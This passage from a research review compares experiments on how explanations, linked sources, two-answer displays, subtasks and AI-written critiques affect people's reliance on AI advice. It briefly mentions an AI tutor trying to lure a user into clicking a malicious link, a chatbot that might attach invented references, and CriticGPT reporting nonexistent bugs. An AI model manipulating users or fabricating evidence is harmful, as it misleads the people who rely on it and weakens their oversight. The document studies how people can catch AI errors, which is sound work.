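Explanations did not significantly change how often people used right or wrong verdicts, and d′ was about 1.0 in all three groups. But either kind of explanation made participants much less likely to open every document, perhaps because the text already summarized the evidence.

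Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence lets people evaluate an AI's output successfully, and that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when evidence is available. The experiment can't establish the first conclusion because every group had the evidence. Participants said they had used it in 68 percent of their decisions, which shows that they valued it but not how well they would have done without it. The second conclusion is plausible but uncertain. Each group judged wrong verdicts fewer than 300 times, so the data can't rule out that an explanation made people ten percentage points more likely to accept a wrong verdict.

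The study also had no group that saw the documents without the AI's verdict, so we can't tell whether the AI added anything. The documents alone might have been enough. In a pilot test, people tended to read them and ignore the AI, so the researchers changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict.

The AI's certainty percentage influenced participants but didn't help them. The researchers had chosen claims so that the AI was wrong equally often at high and low certainty, yet participants used 63 percent of the high-certainty verdicts and 47 percent of the low-certainty ones. They also sent about a quarter of the AI's correct verdicts for more research. This takes up a fact-checker's time but doesn't lead to a published mistake, so it may be acceptable.

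Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared answers with and without sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 online participants eight difficult yes-or-no questions, along with answers from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. Each participant saw some answers with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to web pages, some with both and some with neither.

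| Answer shown with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Seconds spent, AI right | Seconds spent, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 67.2% | 21.8% | 63 | 53 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 65 | 63 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 74 | 83 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 78 | 86 |

Sources alone raised error detection by 10 points and acceptance of right answers by 6. People took about 11 seconds longer with sources when the answer was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong, possibly because they were trying to reconcile the answer with the web page. Adding an explanation removed most of the gain in error detection. A designer who wants people to catch mistakes would therefore do better to show sources without an explanation, although people rated answers with both as better justified.

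Error detection was low throughout because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong. Without sources, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. With sources, they accepted right answers slightly more often than wrong ones.

Most participants (189 of the 308) never opened a link. When the answer was wrong, people who clicked on a source gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but didn't click and 20 percent when there were no links. More careful people may have been more likely to click. Almost two-thirds of those who clicked still accepted the wrong answer, although the pages were relevant and generally accurate.

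Some participants treated the links themselves as a sign of quality, and 29 said they had rejected answers for lacking sources. This rule would fail with a chatbot that attached irrelevant or invented references to its wrong answers. Warren and colleagues suggest that putting the documents beside the answer makes people more likely to read them. Their participants opened far more of the evidence, but they were doing a different task.

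An explanation can help people catch an error when it contradicts itself. Three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contained contradictions, and none of those for right answers did, so anyone who noticed a contradiction had good reason to reject the answer. One explanation stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People rejected only 30 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, but this was more than the 17 percent they rejected when the explanations were consistent. The explanations concerned different questions, so the contradictions may not account for the whole difference.

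Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and then encouraged them to question its answers. Participants changed their own answer in only three of 47 tasks, each time from wrong to right. In two of those tasks, ChatGPT had switched to the right answer too.

### Two possible answers or several smaller questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of help on questions where GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, had low confidence. The questions included reading comprehension, science, web searches and judging whether another AI assistant was behaving suspiciously.

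In one design, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. In the other, the model split the question into parts, about nine on average, and people helped with the parts it was unsure of. The model then combined the results into a final answer. The figures below are for the 122 questions the researchers kept for the final comparison.

| Share of answers that were right | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
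|---|---|---|---|
| People unaided | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People shown two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| People given subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Showing people two AI answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right (p = 0.006). When it was wrong, the gain of 5.3 points could be due to chance, though the data are also compatible with a gain of nearly 13 points. About two-thirds of the overall improvement came from questions the AI got right. People adopted one of the suggestions in 61 percent of the cases where the AI was wrong. Overall, they did about as well as the AI alone, which was right 37.7 percent of the time.

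Subtasks did not raise accuracy overall. Individuals who used them were slightly less accurate than unaided people, and majority votes on each question were 29.5 percent accurate with subtasks and 35.2 percent without help. The researchers nevertheless describe both designs as improvements in the paper's introduction. Subtasks didn't produce the lopsided pattern seen with two answers, but they made no significant difference to accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong. The researchers suggest that people relied less on the AI because they couldn't see its answers to the subtasks, but they also describe the interface as showing those answers on the screen.

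Splitting a question into subtasks might work better in some subjects than in others. By majority vote, people given subtasks got 11 of 20 web-search questions right, compared with nine for unaided people and six for the AI. These questions often required several separate facts, and people answered about half the subtasks. On reading comprehension, subtasks raised the score from six to 10 out of 16, but the AI answered almost all of them and also scored 10 on its own.

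On the 17 questions about suspicious behavior, unaided people got nine right and people with subtasks got none. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. The model divided the conversation into 10 questions about gardening, including weeds and how to keep cats away. None of them was about whether the tutor was suspicious, so people had no chance to judge that. On the remaining questions, people scored 36 out of 105 with subtasks and 34 without, so the design helped little there either.

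Another approach is to give people only the questions the AI is likely to get wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues used confidence to decide whose answer to accept on 952 questions, which raised accuracy from 68.9 percent with the AI alone to 69.3 percent. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions, but the AI's confidence did not reliably identify them. On questions about suspicious behavior, it was no better than chance. The approach had worked somewhat better for checking facts in AI-written sentences. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) combined human and AI judgments on that task and reached 89.3 percent accuracy, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone.

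Splitting the advice instead of the task has also mostly made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI supplemented its overall recommendation with a separate one for each kind of data in a case. Participants relied on the AI appropriately in 61.8 percent of cases with only the overall recommendation, 63.1 percent with the separate ones added and 66.9 percent with explanations as well. But for every point they gained in following right advice, they lost 0.88 of a point in rejecting wrong advice. They would have lost one point if they had simply agreed more often with all advice.

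### Reasons against an answer

Most explanations support the AI's answer. A two-sided explanation also gives evidence for alternatives, which a person can weigh against the recommendation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which reasons against the AI's prediction reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. It proposes showing such reasons when a user's trust is high, on the hypothesis that this would stop users from accepting wrong answers more often than it would lead them to reject correct ones.

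Other evidence is less encouraging. Bansal and colleagues' two-sided highlights made people agree less with uncertain recommendations but did not make people significantly more accurate. When GPT-5-mini gave two answers with an argument for each, people still often adopted a suggestion when the AI was wrong. Two arguments help only if the reader can tell which is better, or if one of them supports the right answer.

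Evaluative AI, proposed by Tim Miller, presents evidence for and against each possible answer instead of recommending one. This removes a recommendation that people might accept without thinking, but gives them more to read. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) predicts that, compared with conventional explanations, evaluative AI leads to fewer mistakes when the AI is wrong and slower decisions when the AI is right.

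A model can also look for flaws in an answer that someone has to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to criticize summaries of short texts. One summary said a story took place in a medieval kingdom, and the model pointed out that the setting was a video game. Paid reviewers found about 50 percent more flaws when they could see the critiques. Seeing critiques also helped them find the intended flaw 50 percent more often in summaries that people had written to mislead.

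Most of the flaws these reviewers reported came directly from the model, which had to produce a criticism even for a perfect summary. The gain therefore depended on the reviewers recognizing good criticisms. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that larger models could detect flaws they did not put into words. A reviewer who relies on the critique to point out problems would miss these flaws.

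Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to computer code. The researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then compared reviews by other programmers with reviews by CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs. The bugs had not been picked to suit the model, because the researchers had asked the programmers inserting them to check that a critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT answers that human raters had marked as flawless.

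CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real problems but also included more invented problems and trivial complaints. The researchers could adjust the length, which is similar to changing an observer's response bias.

Programmers who started from the model's comments caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented bugs. They often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own, so they mainly filtered out false criticisms while the model did most of the searching. This division of labor is useful if the person can recognize an invented bug, but McAleese and colleagues warn that invented bugs could also mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

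Their tests cannot measure how often reviewers would reject good code, because every program in the two main test sets contained a known bug. A fairer test for an operator's purposes would include both faulty and sound programs and measure how often reviewers rejected each kind, with and without the critic.

Critiques may also make reviewers' judgments more alike. In a small trial for *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a research paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The paper raises the possibility that the critique anchored the four readers, though four ratings are far too few to establish this. If it did, asking several people to check the same output would provide less protection, because they would all tend to miss whatever the critique left out.

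### Trained operators and time pressure

None of these experiments tested a remedy on trained operators who had to decide quickly.

| Remedy | Participants | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back advice | Online workers | One design added a 30-second wait |
| Documents beside the answer | Online workers | Limit of five minutes per claim |
| Links to sources | Online workers | Just over a minute per question |
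| Two answers, or subtasks | Online workers experienced in evaluating AI | Suggested limit of 10 minutes per question |
| Critiques of code | Paid programmers, typically with five years' experience of the language | About 50 minutes per review |

The programmers came closest to being skilled professionals doing their own work, but they could run the code and look things up. The dermatology trial tested the answer-first design on physicians, but they were judging photographs rather than treating patients. The simulator studies came closer to an operator's working conditions, but they mostly tested displays of an agent's reasoning and uncertainty, usually on students.

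Some of these remedies would be hard to apply to live supervision, such as monitoring an autopilot. The operator has no separate moment to give their own answer before the machine acts, and a 30-second delay could use up the time available for recovery. Opening a source takes attention away from the rest of the screen. A model that looked for flaws in a plan would leave the operator with less searching to do, but any flaw it invented would add a false alarm when the crew might already be dealing with several real ones.
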